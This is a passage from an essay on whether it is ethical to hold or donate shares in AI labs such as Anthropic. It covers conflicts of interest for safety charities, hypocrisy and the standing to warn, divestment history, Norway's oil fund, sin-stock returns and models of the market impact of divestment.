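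Rowe offered mostly his own feelings as evidence, and wondered whether he was just nostalgic for a smaller movement. But other people noticed similar things. *Incoming money integrity and collective action problems*, another post on the forum, warned that charities might all start pitching directly to Anthropic's staff and might be dishonest to raise more. *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder* guessed that most of the donations would go to inoffensive safety research of the kind that AI companies already do themselves. If that's right, a charity that wants the money has a reason to become inoffensive even if nobody at Anthropic asks it to.

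The prospect of a donation can influence a charity before it receives any money. Many of Anthropic's employees can't donate most of their shares until spring 2027, so a charity could spend a year softening its reports for a donor who then gives everything to a different charity. Unlike the missionaries who received $100,000 from Rockefeller, it would get nothing.

### Rules a charity could adopt

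METR refuses money from AI companies and their executives, which works well against the temptation to please labs in return for funding. Because METR has stated the rule in advance, its staff and everyone who reads its tests know that the staff have nothing to gain by pleasing a lab's executives. But a rule like this has gaps. It doesn't cover an engineer who has $20 million in lab shares but isn't an executive, and a charity could refuse money from labs while taking grants from a foundation that owns lab shares.

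Not every charity needs such a rule. METR's judgements about AI models would be worth little if people thought the labs had paid for them, whereas a charity that hands out mosquito nets doesn't judge AI models. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* is mainly about organisations that are meant to oversee Anthropic and that Anthropic's own people may soon fund. These organisations have the strongest reason to refuse such funding. This is a problem for donors who believe they owe the world some protection from AI, because some of the groups best placed to provide it should be the most reluctant to take their money. These donors could pay for government or university work through a fund that hides their names from grant recipients.

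A charity that accepts a gift of shares should probably sell them at once. Suppose it keeps $50 million in Anthropic shares and campaigns for a law that would delay the company's next model. If the law passes and the shares fall by a fifth, the charity's own campaign will have cost it $10 million. Cash doesn't create that conflict, though the hope of another gift still might. In the replies to Rowe, Marcus Abramovitch advised people with money and influence to keep talking to a trusted friend who knew them before they had either and who has no incentive to agree with them. A trustee who doesn't depend on the donor could give a charity much the same help.

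Gladden's final resolution is also still fairly useful, because it was about asking for money, which is what Rowe and the other worried posters saw changing people. A safety charity that adopted it could still accept the engineer's $1 million if she offered it unprompted, but it couldn't send a fund-raiser to San Francisco to look for more engineers.

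## Endorsement, hypocrisy and the standing to warn

Gladden thought a church couldn't decently take Rockefeller's money while condemning him. People say much the same about investors who warn about AI. A critic of Tallinn, for example, could complain that he signalled approval of Anthropic by investing in it, that his warnings are hypocritical because he profits from what he condemns, or that he has no standing to criticise a company he helped to start.

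Complaints about endorsement, hypocrisy and involvement don't always apply to the same people. Someone who secretly buys AI shares doesn't signal endorsement, but he is a hypocrite if he campaigns against owning them. An investor who thinks AI is harmless endorses the lab without hypocrisy. A founder who resigned, gave away her shares and now opposes the lab no longer endorses it, but she was involved in it.

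### Signalling approval

Wei Dai is a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and, according to Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, for his long-standing contributions to AI safety. He turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He later explained that he mainly wanted to avoid signalling approval of Anthropic's plans and its views on safety, or taking part in something he thought increased the risk of catastrophe. Separately, he worried that a stake would bias what he thought and said about the company. Tallinn assumed that Dai had been asking what policy everyone in his position should follow, but Dai said he relied mostly on common-sense ethics and ordinary game theory.

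Somebody asked Dai whether he regretted refusing to invest, since he could have done a lot of good with 350 times the money. He said he didn't, partly because he struggles to find people and projects that he can be confident won't do more harm than good.

Dai's example was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. When MIRI was trying to build a safe AI itself, Dai thought it should be campaigning for a pause. Now it does campaign for a pause, and he worries that it focuses too much on the danger of AI with the wrong goals and is too sure of that danger. If that problem turned out to be fairly easy to solve, there could be a backlash while other serious dangers remained. Dai had often regretted directing resources to other people. He thought investing in Anthropic in order to donate the returns would be justified only if the donations were at least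 clearly beneficial. So he seems to treat endorsement as a serious objection to investing, but one that enough good might outweigh.

Tallinn has said that the worry about signalling gave him pause too, and that he discussed it at the time with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who later wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. He invested anyway, and doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had declined. But he finds it plausible, though unclear, that Anthropic's early recruiting benefited from having investors who shared its concerns. That would be awkward for him, because although he believes venture capitalists would have supplied the money if he hadn't, they couldn't have supplied the reputation of someone who had funded AI safety for years.

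Most holders have no such reputation. Nobody notices when a saver buys a few shares through a broker, and nobody infers anything from owning an index fund. People can also read too much into a connection. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, and has objected when people assume he must therefore agree with the company on a particular issue. Investing in a company is better evidence of approval than being married to a founder, but still poor evidence of what the investor thinks about any one decision.

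### Stating concerns in advance

A critic of Anthropic suggested to Tallinn that investors could publish their concerns before investing. Engineers considering joining the company would then know what to watch for, and outsiders could use the list to hold executives to account. The critic also thought that investing makes it socially harder to speak out later, and an investor who has already stated his doubts publicly should find it easier to repeat them. Tallinn agreed that investing can look like endorsement. He added that worries about a start-up doing more harm than good are extremely rare, and that he couldn't remember a case outside AI.

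The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, for a job at Anthropic helping to design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) put the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future in the double digits. He wrote that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, and that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He worried that joining would signal more approval than he felt, and he published his disagreements partly to correct that. He also admitted that some of the signal was accurate, because he felt more comfortable joining Anthropic than joining some of its competitors.

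The correction works for people who read it, but his post is very long. An engineer who hears only that someone known for worrying about AI risk has joined Anthropic will still get the wrong impression.

One reader asked why Carlsmith, given his views, hadn't signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe. Several employees of the big labs had signed. Carlsmith answered that he was still thinking about what kind of public support to require, and that he might sign later. His answer was reasonable, but the question was also fair, because anyone can express concern and people look for something the speaker has done about it.

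Investors could therefore go further and say in advance what would make them sell. An employee who joined Anthropic in 2021 has made similar personal commitments. For example, the employee would treat a severe violation of the company's safety policy as a reason to quit, and has resolved not to count pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay or keep quiet. The full list is private, so outsiders can't check it. An investor who published such a list, along with the size of their stake, would be much easier to hold to their word.

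### Climate donors with oil shares

On the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter compared AI safety donors who own AI shares to climate donors who invest in oil companies, or animal-welfare donors who invest in factory farms. The commenter wrote that it "sounds a bit ridiculous when put like that", and imagined a donor who says he would favour a pause if he thought one were possible, while privately hoping that his Anthropic stock will rise another tenfold first. The commenter worried mainly about conflicts of interest, then about bad publicity.

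Another commenter replied that the difference is in the returns. The commenter saw limited upside in oil and meat, but would invest in them too if someone showed they were likely to do far better than the market.

A third participant roughly estimated what AI shares might earn. If AI transforms the economy, AI companies could grow from 5% of the stock market to 50%. If the whole market also doubled, $1 million in AI shares would become $20 million, compared with $2 million in an index fund and about $1.05 million in a fund that excluded AI. A climate donor gives up far less by avoiding oil shares. The participant still felt uneasy about holding AI shares, partly because doing so could make safety advocates less credible.

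The reply gives a donor a reason to want AI shares, but it does little to answer the original complaint. A climate charity that owned oil shares would look no better after a good year for oil, and would probably look worse.

The comparison also fits some of Anthropic's shareholders poorly. They think a careful lab at the front of the race makes everyone safer, whereas hardly any climate donor thinks drilling for more oil protects the climate. These shareholders are more like a climate donor who buys shares in whichever oil company he expects to manage the switch to clean energy best. People might still find that odd, but they wouldn't find it ridiculous. The original comparison better fits a shareholder who thinks his own lab is also reckless.

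The commenter who made the comparison would exempt index funds, because nobody can avoid all contact with the society they live in. For example, a vegan can accept mail from a postman who eats meat.

### "Look who's talking"

In 2003 Israel's ambassador to Britain said that nothing could justify deliberately targeting innocent civilians, however legitimate the Palestinians' grievances. G. A. Cohen (2006), in *Casting the First Stone*, used the remark to ask who is in a position to condemn terrorists, a separate question from whether terrorists deserve condemnation. Someone accused of a wrong can deny doing it or argue that it was justified or excusable. Cohen was interested in a third response, which is to challenge the critic's standing.

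People can deflect criticism by replying "Look who's talking". *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame* (Patrick Todd, 2019) quotes an example in which Shapiro complains that Goldstein didn't come to the club last night, and Goldstein points out that Shapiro missed two evenings the week before. Unless Shapiro can point to a relevant difference, he has lost some of his power to condemn, even if his criticism was sound.

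A shareholder who tells others that it is wrong to own AI shares is in Shapiro's position. Tallinn and Moskovitz mostly say instead that labs should slow down or should stop using AI to build AI. They don't train models themselves, so a lab can't quite accuse them of doing the same thing.

It also depends on what is wrong with hypocrisy. R. Jay Wallace, one of the philosophers who signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, gave an influential answer in 2010. As Carey summarises it, hypocrisy expresses the attitude that other people should meet different standards from one's own. Everyone has an interest in avoiding disapproval, and Wallace's hypocrite protects that interest for himself while disapproving of others for the same conduct. A gap between words and deeds isn't enough to make someone a hypocrite because, as Isserow and Klein point out, people often change their minds or give in to weakness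 of will.

Moskovitz does fairly well by Wallace's standard. If every leading lab slowed down, his nonprofit's Anthropic shares would probably lose value, so his own philanthropy would share the sacrifice he is asking for. A shareholder who demanded strict rules for OpenAI but lobbied to exempt the lab he partly owned would be a hypocrite in Wallace's sense.

Philosophers still disagree about this account. In *Hypocrisy as Two-Faced*, Shea lists others, on which the hypocrite's fault is deceit or a lack of moral seriousness, and thinks that all the proposals face serious objections. *Why the Moral Equality Account of Hypocrisy Does Not Fail After All* (2024) defends the idea that hypocrites lose their standing because they implicitly deny that people are equals. The dispute matters less to an investor who discloses his shares, since he at least isn't deceiving anyone.

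One of Todd's reviewers doubted that a hypocrite's blame is objectionable, and suggested that the only thing wrong may be his failure to blame himself as well. Todd replies that a colleague who never answers emails on time and never reproaches himself for it is annoying, but he is more annoying when he complains that your reply is late. On either view, an investor who criticises the lab can improve his position by criticising his own conduct too. Tallinn has partly done this by accepting that the criticism of his investment is fair if people should choose as if they were setting a policy for everyone like them.

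### "You're involved in it yourself"

Cohen's other retort applies to a critic who shares responsibility for the act he condemns. A Nazi officer can't condemn his subordinate for obeying the officer's own order, although everyone else can. An arms dealer's customer might use a milder version, such as "you helped me to do it" or "you gave me the means". Cohen seems to have thought that a critic can lose his standing through involvement that wasn't wrong.

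A lab can use this retort against an early investor because he paid for its computers. It is much less effective against someone who bought shares from another investor, and a lab can't use it against outsiders. Tallinn's investment, for example, gives Anthropic no answer to the people who protested outside its headquarters.

Todd thinks involvement alone never removes anyone's standing. Some of the retorts on Cohen's list, such as "you forced me to do it", work because they excuse the wrongdoer. The rest work only when the critic's involvement shows that he isn't really committed to the values he appeals to, which makes them a form of the hypocrisy charge.

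The two views differ when an investor backs a lab because it promises to stop if its models become dangerous, and the lab then breaks the promise. Cohen would apparently let the lab reply that the investor gave it the means to do so. Todd would let the investor criticize the lab, since the investor cared about safety all along. Todd seems right about this case, because the investor has more to complain about than a stranger does. His view gives less support to an investor who expected the lab to cut corners and kept the shares for the profit.

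### Whether a warning needs standing

Cohen, Wallace and Todd were all writing about blame, but a warning can be true and useful whoever gives it. A smoker who tells his daughter that cigarettes cause cancer is correct. A mechanic who has damaged a car's brakes is in no position to blame the driver for a crash, but the driver should listen when he says that the brakes are about to fail. The mechanic knows this because he was involved, and early investors and employees may likewise know things about a lab that outsiders don't.

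A lab also cannot tell a critic to mind his own business, because the danger, if it is real, falls on everybody. Todd treats this reply as separate from "who are you to blame me?"

Few listeners can check a forecast about AI for themselves, so they look at the speaker's behaviour for signs that he believes what he says. If a man announces that a bridge is about to collapse and then drives his family across it, people will reasonably doubt him. Owning AI shares isn't much like driving across the bridge, because selling them would hardly make the owner any safer. A person who expects a catastrophe can consistently hold the shares, especially if he is spending the gains on preventing it. Listeners would have more reason to doubt someone who predicted extinction within five years but was keeping his shares for a retirement 30 years away.

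Many warnings also contain a demand. When Tallinn says labs must stop using AI to build AI, he is telling people what to do as well as what to expect. A paper presented at the University of Oxford's *Moral Philosophy Seminar* (2025) treats blame as only one of several kinds of moral engagement that a hypocrite can misuse. If that is correct, a shareholder's demand for a slowdown is open to the charge of hypocrisy much as blame would be, while his forecast is not. But if labs ought to slow down, they ought to do so even if the person demanding it has lost the standing to make that demand, and somebody with no shares can make it instead.

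### Warning against one's own interest

In the comments on Carlsmith's post, a reader asked why he was comfortable taking equity in Anthropic when his job might require him to say that a model was unsafe. Another commenter pointed out that a call for caution can be more believable from someone who would lose money by it.

The commenter thought this worked mainly inside the company. An employee can tell her colleagues that delaying a model will lower the value of everyone's shares, including her own, and that they should delay it anyway. Outsiders find it hard to tell what is good for a lab's business, and many believe labs talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. The commenter thought it was better to have no financial interest at all when speaking to that audience.

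Investors who want the public to believe their warnings could publicly support a particular law that would delay the lab's next model. Outsiders can't rule out that a statement that AI may kill everyone might be good advertising, but support for such a law is much harder to explain that way.

Carlsmith decided to accept the equity for now and said he might give it up later. His reasons included the money he could donate, but also his own security and freedom, and perhaps raising children. A colleague at Anthropic had considered giving up all of their equity, mainly so that the company would have at least one employee visibly free of financial bias in a crisis. The colleague decided to keep it, expecting that giving it up would have little effect on the decisions themselves. One commenter thought the case for refusing was stronger for Carlsmith, because he was more likely to end up in a position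 where public trust in him mattered.

Dai doesn't have this problem, since he has no Anthropic shares. He also gave up a fortune, which is better evidence of sincerity than a shareholder's assurance that he would be willing to lose one. But Dai presumably didn't know how large it would be when he turned it down.

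## What responsible investors do about sin stocks

Dai was deciding for himself, but churches, universities and pension funds have turned down shares for generations. A sin stock is a share that many people avoid on moral grounds, such as one in a tobacco, alcohol or gambling company. Divestment means selling such shares, or refusing to hold them, for moral or political reasons.

### Why investors refuse shares

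The oldest reason for avoiding sin stocks is to avoid taking part in wrongdoing. *Socially responsible investing* traces the idea to the Quakers of Philadelphia, whose yearly meeting told members in 1758 to stop buying and selling slaves. Around the same time, John Wesley, one of the founders of Methodism, preached that Christians shouldn't make money by hurting their neighbours, and called people who sold spirits to anyone "poisoners general". According to *Risk and Responsibility* (Kincaid and Clairmont, 2022), modern responsible investing grew out of churches' later decisions to limit their shares in alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies.

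Two American Methodists started the Pax World Fund in 1971 for people who didn't want to profit from the Vietnam War. The fund also refused alcohol, tobacco and gambling shares. In 2005 it had to sell its stake in Starbucks because the company had put its name on a liqueur. The rule applied even though the sale was unlikely to reduce drinking. Nagell (2011), in *Investor responsibility and Norway's Government Pension Fund*, describes the thinking behind such rules, which is that association with a bad company taints the investor whether or not he has any effect on it. She objects that this gives too little weight to consequences. Pax World's investors seem to have had doubts too, since they voted in 2006 to relax the rule.

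Norway adopted ethical guidelines for its state fund in 2004 for a different reason, to avoid complicity. The fund invests the country's oil and gas income and is worth more than $2 trillion. The commission that proposed the guidelines thought shareholders contribute to what a company produces. It was less sure that they are complicit in everything the company does, so it wanted some systematic or causal connection between the company's business and the wrong.

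The Norwegian government's *Guidelines for Observation and Exclusion of companies* (2022) bar the fund from investing in companies that make tobacco, recreational cannabis, or weapons that violate humanitarian principles in normal use, such as nuclear and chemical weapons. The guidelines also let the fund exclude a company for its conduct if there is an "unacceptable risk" that it contributes to or is responsible for serious wrongs such as severe environmental damage or gross corruption. The list of wrongs ends with "other particularly serious violations of fundamental ethical norms", which would presumably cover a reckless AI lab. A Council on Ethics investigates companies and advises the central bank, which makes the decision.

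Exclusion is rare and needn't be permanent. In *Ethical exclusions*, Berle, He and Ødegaard (2025) count 189 firms that the fund excluded for varying periods between 2004 and 2021. At the end of that period, it still owned shares in about 10,000 firms. It readmitted a South African gold miner that had changed its conduct, and in 2019 it readmitted Walmart, which it had excluded over labour and human rights.

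Nagell sees a paradox here, because if complicity depends on how much an investor contributes, a fund that owns tiny stakes in thousands of companies has little reason to worry about complicity. An official evaluation identified another oddity: the fund publishes its exclusions. An investor who only wants to avoid complicity can sell quietly, so publishing makes more sense as a way to shame the company and encourage other investors to follow.

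The campaign against apartheid in South Africa openly aimed to change conduct. In 1977 Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister on the board of General Motors, drew up rules for American companies operating there, including equal pay and unsegregated canteens. In 1987 he concluded that the rules hadn't ended apartheid and told the companies to leave. By then many universities, churches and city governments had sold their shares in companies that stayed. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, whom Nagell discusses, thought selling could be justified when it was likely to help the public recognise the wrong. Economists later found little effect on the companies' share prices, but public condemnation can work without affecting prices.

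Pressure needs a demand that the company can meet and a reward for meeting it. In the economic model in *Socially Responsible Divestment*, an investor who simply refuses to buy deprives a harmful firm of capital but gives it no reason to reform. Promising to buy if the firm reforms gives it a reason, though the investor's money then helps it grow. Investors with very strong moral concerns can achieve less, because the firm expects them to stay away whatever it does. Someone who would never own shares in an AI lab therefore has little to offer it in return for better behaviour, whereas a pension fund could offer to buy shares once the lab accepted outside testing.

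### Sandberg's challenge

In *The Ethics of Investing*, the philosopher Sandberg (2008) asked whether ethical investors were making a difference. He thought the usual policy of avoiding bad companies was too rigid, and ineffective because any one investor is a tiny part of the market. He thought small shareholders who stay and complain rarely change anything either. One of the more radical alternatives he defended was to make as much money as possible, from any company, and give it to good causes. Tallinn's defence of his Anthropic stake is fairly close to this.

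The challenge is most damaging to investors who say they are changing companies, because they need evidence for that factual claim. An investor who only wants clean hands can accept Sandberg's other claims and deny that they matter. Cowton and Sandberg, in *Socially responsible investment*, define ethical investors by their concern with the source of a return as well as its size. But an investor who answers doubts about his influence by appealing to clean hands can't go on claiming credit for that influence.

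### Causing, contributing and being linked

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights offer a way to describe how closely an investor is connected to a company's wrongdoing. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in 2011, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, included the same distinctions in its guidelines for multinational companies that year.

A factory causes harm if it makes its workers handle dangerous chemicals without protection. A clothing brand contributes to harm if it changes its order at the last minute and refuses to move the deadline, and its supplier then forces people to work through the night. If the supplier secretly sends embroidery out to children, against its contract, the brand has probably neither caused nor contributed to the child labour, but it is still directly linked to it because the embroidery is on its clothes.

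These distinctions determine a business's duties. A business that causes or contributes to a harm should stop doing so and help repair the damage. One that is only linked to a harm has no duty under the standard to repair it, but should use whatever influence it has to reduce the harm. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, and the more serious the harm, the sooner it should see results or leave.

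A minority shareholder normally falls into the linked group, according to the OECD's 2017 advice to institutional investors. Norway's fund once argued that the OECD guidelines didn't cover minority shareholders at all. It owned less than 1% of the Korean company POSCO, and in 2012 campaigners complained about a steelworks that POSCO planned to build in India, where villagers stood to lose their land. Norway's own complaints office disagreed with the fund's argument.

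The standard was written for businesses, including funds, so it doesn't strictly bind a saver with a few shares. By analogy, though, she would be linked to the wrongs that a reckless lab causes. An early investor is harder to classify. One who led a funding round, knew the money would pay for training large models and advised the board looks rather like a contributor. The UN's human rights office has said that a bank can go from being linked to a harm to contributing to it if it knows about the harm for long enough and does nothing. Much the same could be true of a shareholder.

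This view is less strict than Sandbu's, on which shareholders are generally complicit, but stricter than Smith's, because shareholders should act before they have gained anything. It covers potential as well as actual harm, so an investor can't wait for a catastrophe to happen before thinking about it.

Norway hasn't fully accepted the standard. Its guidelines cover companies that contribute to a wrong or are responsible for it, but not those merely linked to one. NYU Stern's *The Norwegian Pension Fund Hits Pause on Responsible Investing* (2025) reports that parliament voted in 2025 against making the UN and OECD standards the basis of the ethics council's work, though the fund's own investment policy refers to them.

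### Whether shunned shares pay more

Suppose a cigarette maker pays its shareholders $8 a share every year, forever. If investors want a return of 8%, they will pay $100 for a share. Now suppose so many people refuse to own the stock that the remaining buyers can demand 10%. They will pay only $80. The people who owned the share when it became disreputable lose $20, and the people who buy it afterwards earn 10% instead of 8%.

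Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk looked for this effect in *The Price of Sin* (2009). They compared nearly 200 American tobacco, alcohol and gambling stocks with shares in similar businesses, such as food, soft drinks and entertainment. Between 1965 and 2006 the sin stocks returned roughly three percentage points a year more, after adjusting for factors such as company size. Pension plans and similar institutions, which worry about public disapproval, also owned less of the sin stocks than of comparable shares. Hong and Kacperczyk started the comparison in 1965 because smoking had only recently become disreputable. They thought part of the extra return might compensate investors for the risk of lawsuits, which tobacco companies faced.

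Later researchers have disputed the premium. Andreas Hoepner and Hampus Adamsson found that it largely disappeared when they gave big companies more weight than small ones, as real portfolios usually do. David Blitz and Frank Fabozzi argued in *Sin Stocks Revisited* (2017) that sin stocks did well because the companies were very profitable and didn't expand recklessly, and that respectable companies with the same traits did just as well. But Berle, He and Ødegaard reported in an earlier paper that the companies excluded by Norway's fund returned about 5% a year more than expected, even after allowing for those traits. Shunned shares have probably returned somewhat more than others, but it is still uncertain how much of that is due to the shunning.

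If shunning sin stocks does raise their returns, it shifts money, and some political power, to investors who have no scruples about owning them. Suppose two people each invest $1 million for 30 years. One avoids sin stocks and earns 7% a year, while the other buys only sin stocks and earns 10%. The first ends up with $7.6 million and the second with $17.4 million, which he can spend on himself or on lobbying against smoking laws.

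Whether this should trouble an abstainer depends on where the premium comes from. If it comes from ordinary profitability, she can buy other profitable companies and lose nothing. If it compensates shareholders for the risk of lawsuits, she gives up the extra return but also avoids the risk. The premium may also exist because shunning lowers the share price without changing what the company does. That would be more uncomfortable, because she would be giving up returns to help create a discount that only investors without her scruples can use.

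*Deontological and Utilitarian Responses to Sacrificial Dilemmas Predict Disapproval of Sin Stocks* (Niszczota et al., 2022) reports three studies with about 1,300 people. People disapproved of sin stocks more if they scored high on refusing to do harm, and also if they scored high on seeking the best outcome. One might expect people who judge actions by their results to be relaxed about sin stocks, but they may believe that refusing the shares does some good, or may not have thought of Sandberg's alternative.

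Buyers of AI shares have little reason to expect a sin premium, because hardly any large investors shun them. They could even face the $20 loss in the cigarette example if AI became disreputable while they held the shares. This is a problem for a mission hedger, because investors would be most likely to turn against AI labs after a serious accident, which is when the hedger would most want money for safety work.

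### An AI lab and a tobacco maker

Tobacco kills more than 7 million people a year, according to the World Health Organization, and no serious scientist disputes that it kills on a huge scale. The worst danger from an AI lab, human extinction, is a forecast. A 1% risk of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, about as many as tobacco causes in eleven years, but the real risk could be far higher or lower. An ethics committee can look up the deaths from tobacco, but to exclude a lab it would have to take a side in an argument among experts.

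The lab looks worse than a tobacco company when we compare who bears the harm. Most people who die from tobacco chose to smoke, although many started as teenagers and then couldn't stop, and about 1.6 million non-smokers die from it each year. If AI causes a catastrophe, it will kill people who never used it and had no way to opt out of the risk.

Unlike tobacco, AI could bring enormous benefits. Cigarettes give smokers some pleasure and governments some tax, but few people think the world would be worse without them, so an investor can reject tobacco without having to weigh much against its harms. With AI, she has to weigh possible cures for diseases against a possible catastrophe.

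It also matters whether the company could make its money safely. Cigarettes harm people when used as intended. Tobacco companies have moved into vapes and heated tobacco, which are probably less harmful, but the Norwegian rules exclude any company that produces tobacco. Most of what an AI lab sells today, such as help with writing code, is fairly harmless by comparison, and the worry is mainly about the more powerful models it is building. A lab could in principle build them more slowly, or stop, so investors have more reason to try pressure before exclusion with a lab than with a tobacco maker. Someone who thinks nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely will find this less convincing, because she thinks the lab has no safe way to reach its main goal.

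Nuclear weapons may be a closer comparison than tobacco. They might kill a vast number of people or might never be used, and their defenders say that giving them up would leave them to dangerous rivals. Amodei makes a similar argument about AI. Norway's fund has long refused to own companies that make nuclear weapons, but in October 2026 a government-appointed committee proposed an exception for companies in allied countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister and former head of NATO, had called it a paradox that Norway relies on NATO's nuclear deterrent but won't invest in the companies behind it. Fawzi Warsame, who leads the youth wing of Stoltenberg's own party, gave a reply that a critic of AI shares could also use: "We can't rely on earning money at the risk of wiping out humanity" (Norway's News in English, *Oil Fund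 ethics review stirs up a storm*, 2026).

Tobacco shares are also much easier to avoid than AI shares. They make up less than 1% of the MSCI World index, which tracks large and medium-sized companies in rich countries, so leaving them out could hardly change a year's return by more than one percentage point. By contrast, roughly 20% of the index is in seven companies linked to AI, according to *What do investors believe about AI?* (Caldecott, 2026). They are Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Broadcom and SpaceXAI. If those seven doubled in value in a year while everything else rose 5%, the index would gain 24% and a fund without them would gain 5%. If they halved instead, the index would lose 6% and the fund would still gain 5%.

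A person may take that gamble with her own savings, but it is harder for pension trustees to justify because they have a legal duty to the people whose money they manage. They can still avoid Anthropic alone at little cost. Avoiding everyone who profits from advanced AI is harder, since the seven include companies that make the chips, and both Amazon and Alphabet have invested in Anthropic. The difficulty of selling may excuse investors who keep their shares, but it doesn't make the companies less dangerous.

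### What funds and churches did about AI

Norway's fund faced this problem in 2025, over a war rather than the risk of extinction. In August it sold its shares in Caterpillar because the Israeli army used the company's bulldozers in Gaza. The fund's ethics council planned to review technology companies next, including Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, which supplied cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund’s ethics rules* (2025) reported that parliament suspended the council's work in November, before it could recommend selling any of them.

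Stoltenberg argued that selling some of the world's largest companies would defeat the purpose of a broad index fund that pays for about a quarter of Norway's budget. He feared a sale of technology shares worth up to $230 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025). Cecilie Hellestveit, who resigned from the council in protest, told Bloomberg that the shares had never been at risk and that the decision "had no root in reality" (*Norway Big Tech Holdings Weren’t at Risk, Ex-Ethics Adviser Says*, 2025). Arild Hermstad, the leader of Norway's Green party, concluded that "if you are a big enough company, you can do whatever you want".

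Stoltenberg had a point about the budget, and a fund that exists for future Norwegians has obligations to them. But Norway set up the council to make such judgements independently, and suspending it just before an expensive case made the rules look optional.

The committee that proposed the nuclear exception also wants the fund to try persuasion first, and to exclude a company only if that fails. The council would still assess companies but would no longer recommend what to do about them, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). Financial considerations could sometimes override ethical ones, as Tveitdal (2026), in *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav*, reported. Sandbu, the philosopher who imagined the burglar's backer, now writes for the Financial Times. He warned that weakening the council would invite political interests at home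 and abroad to put more pressure on Norway, as Tollersrud (2026), in *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?*, noted. The government has yet to decide. Under the temporary rules, the fund can't exclude any company on ethical grounds, according to the anti-nuclear campaign ICAN Norge's *Hva skjer med Oljefondets investeringer?*

Other investors have mostly asked questions. In October 2026 a coalition with more than $11 trillion in assets set out what it expects from companies on AI, including published policies, board oversight and evidence that the policies work. Caldecott welcomed this but pointed out that it avoided the questions on which investors disagree, such as whether the most capable models should be open. He listed fifteen such questions, including whether AI progress should slow down. He found that few investors had worked out what they believe about AI, and fewer had written it down. An investor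 who hasn't decided whether the race is too fast has little basis for excluding a company for taking part in it.

Anthropic's listing did prompt some objections. The SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, asked Morgan Stanley to postpone the sale, and on 10 November it urged possible buyers to be cautious. *Anthropic labeled ‘high risk’ as investors’ concerns rise pre-IPO* (Johnson, 2026) reported that researchers and investors were raising concerns about the company's governance and finances the day before trading began. These objections look more like warnings about a risky investment than a refusal to profit from a wrong.

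In *Mega Anthropic IPO*, written for the website Global Catholic, Haveloch-Jones (2026) considered whether Christians should invest in Anthropic, and saw the danger in people's temptation to decide good and evil without God rather than in the technology itself. But no major church or ethical fund seems to have announced that it would refuse Anthropic's shares because of the risk of catastrophe.

Responsible investors' silence about shares in risky AI labs is weak evidence that the shares are acceptable, because investors can be slow to act on a known harm. The US Surgeon General reported in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, and Harvard didn't announce that it had sold its tobacco shares until 1990.

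## The reply that abstaining changes little

Somebody bought the tobacco shares that Harvard sold, and smokers presumably didn't notice. Many people who own AI shares expect the same would happen if they sold. Their argument has four steps:

1. If the holder gives up the shares, someone else will own them.
2. The lab will then have the same money and behave in the same way.
3. So giving up the shares prevents no harm.
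4. So the holder isn't required to give them up.

The first three steps are mostly about how markets work, and economists have studied them closely. The fourth is a moral claim, and someone could accept the other three and still refuse to own the shares.

### Who buys the shares, and at what price

The first step is true of nearly any listed company, because every share sold needs a buyer. NextBillion's *Does Divestment Work?* gives the example of a university that sells ExxonMobil shares for $9 when the market price is $10. A buyer without scruples buys them and resells them for $10, and ExxonMobil loses nothing.

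The example is slightly too simple, because the bargain-hunter has to resell the shares, and most investors already own about as much oil stock as they want. Buying more would make their savings depend more on one industry, so they will want a discount.

A lower share price raises the company's cost of capital, which is the return it has to offer investors. A data centre that should earn 9% is worth building if investors demand 8%, but not if they demand 10%. The second step of the argument is therefore false if selling moves the price enough to change decisions like this one.

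Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, worked out how large the effect should be. When some investors refuse to own a group of companies, the extra return those companies must offer is approximately

P × D × a/(1 − a) × (1 − r²)

Here P is the extra return that investors normally demand for owning shares rather than safe assets, D is the fraction of the stock market made up of shunned companies, and a is the fraction of investors' wealth held by those who shun them. r measures how closely the shunned shares move with all the others, and equals 1 if they always move together.

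For American companies that don't qualify for a well-known ethical index, Berk and van Binsbergen set P at 6%, D at 27%, a at 2% and r at 0.93. The result is 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 of a percentage point, which is $44,000 a year on a $1 billion project. The effect is so small partly because the two groups of shares rise and fall almost together, so an investor who swaps one for the other hardly changes her risk and needs only a small extra return to do it. Even if investors holding a third of all wealth shunned the companies, the effect would be only about 10.6 basis points. Berk and van Binsbergen think over 80% of the market would have to shun them for the effect to matter much.

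They also measured how share prices changed when companies joined or left the index between 2002 and 2021. Share prices rose by about 0.24% when companies joined, which was too small a change to distinguish from chance.

AI shares may be somewhat more sensitive. Suppose investors with 2% of all wealth shunned AI companies that make up a fifth of the market, and r was only 0.7. The formula gives an effect of about 1.2 basis points, assuming the shunned shares are about as volatile as the market. If they were twice as volatile, the effect would be four times as large, about 5 basis points, or $500,000 a year on a $1 billion project. A lab that spends billions on computers would probably not change its plans over that amount.

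Avoiding a single company may do even less. In the model in *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022), investors who refuse one company's shares swap them for other shares held by less scrupulous investors, and no prices change. A saver who avoids Anthropic but keeps her Alphabet shares is doing roughly this.

### Evidence of larger effects

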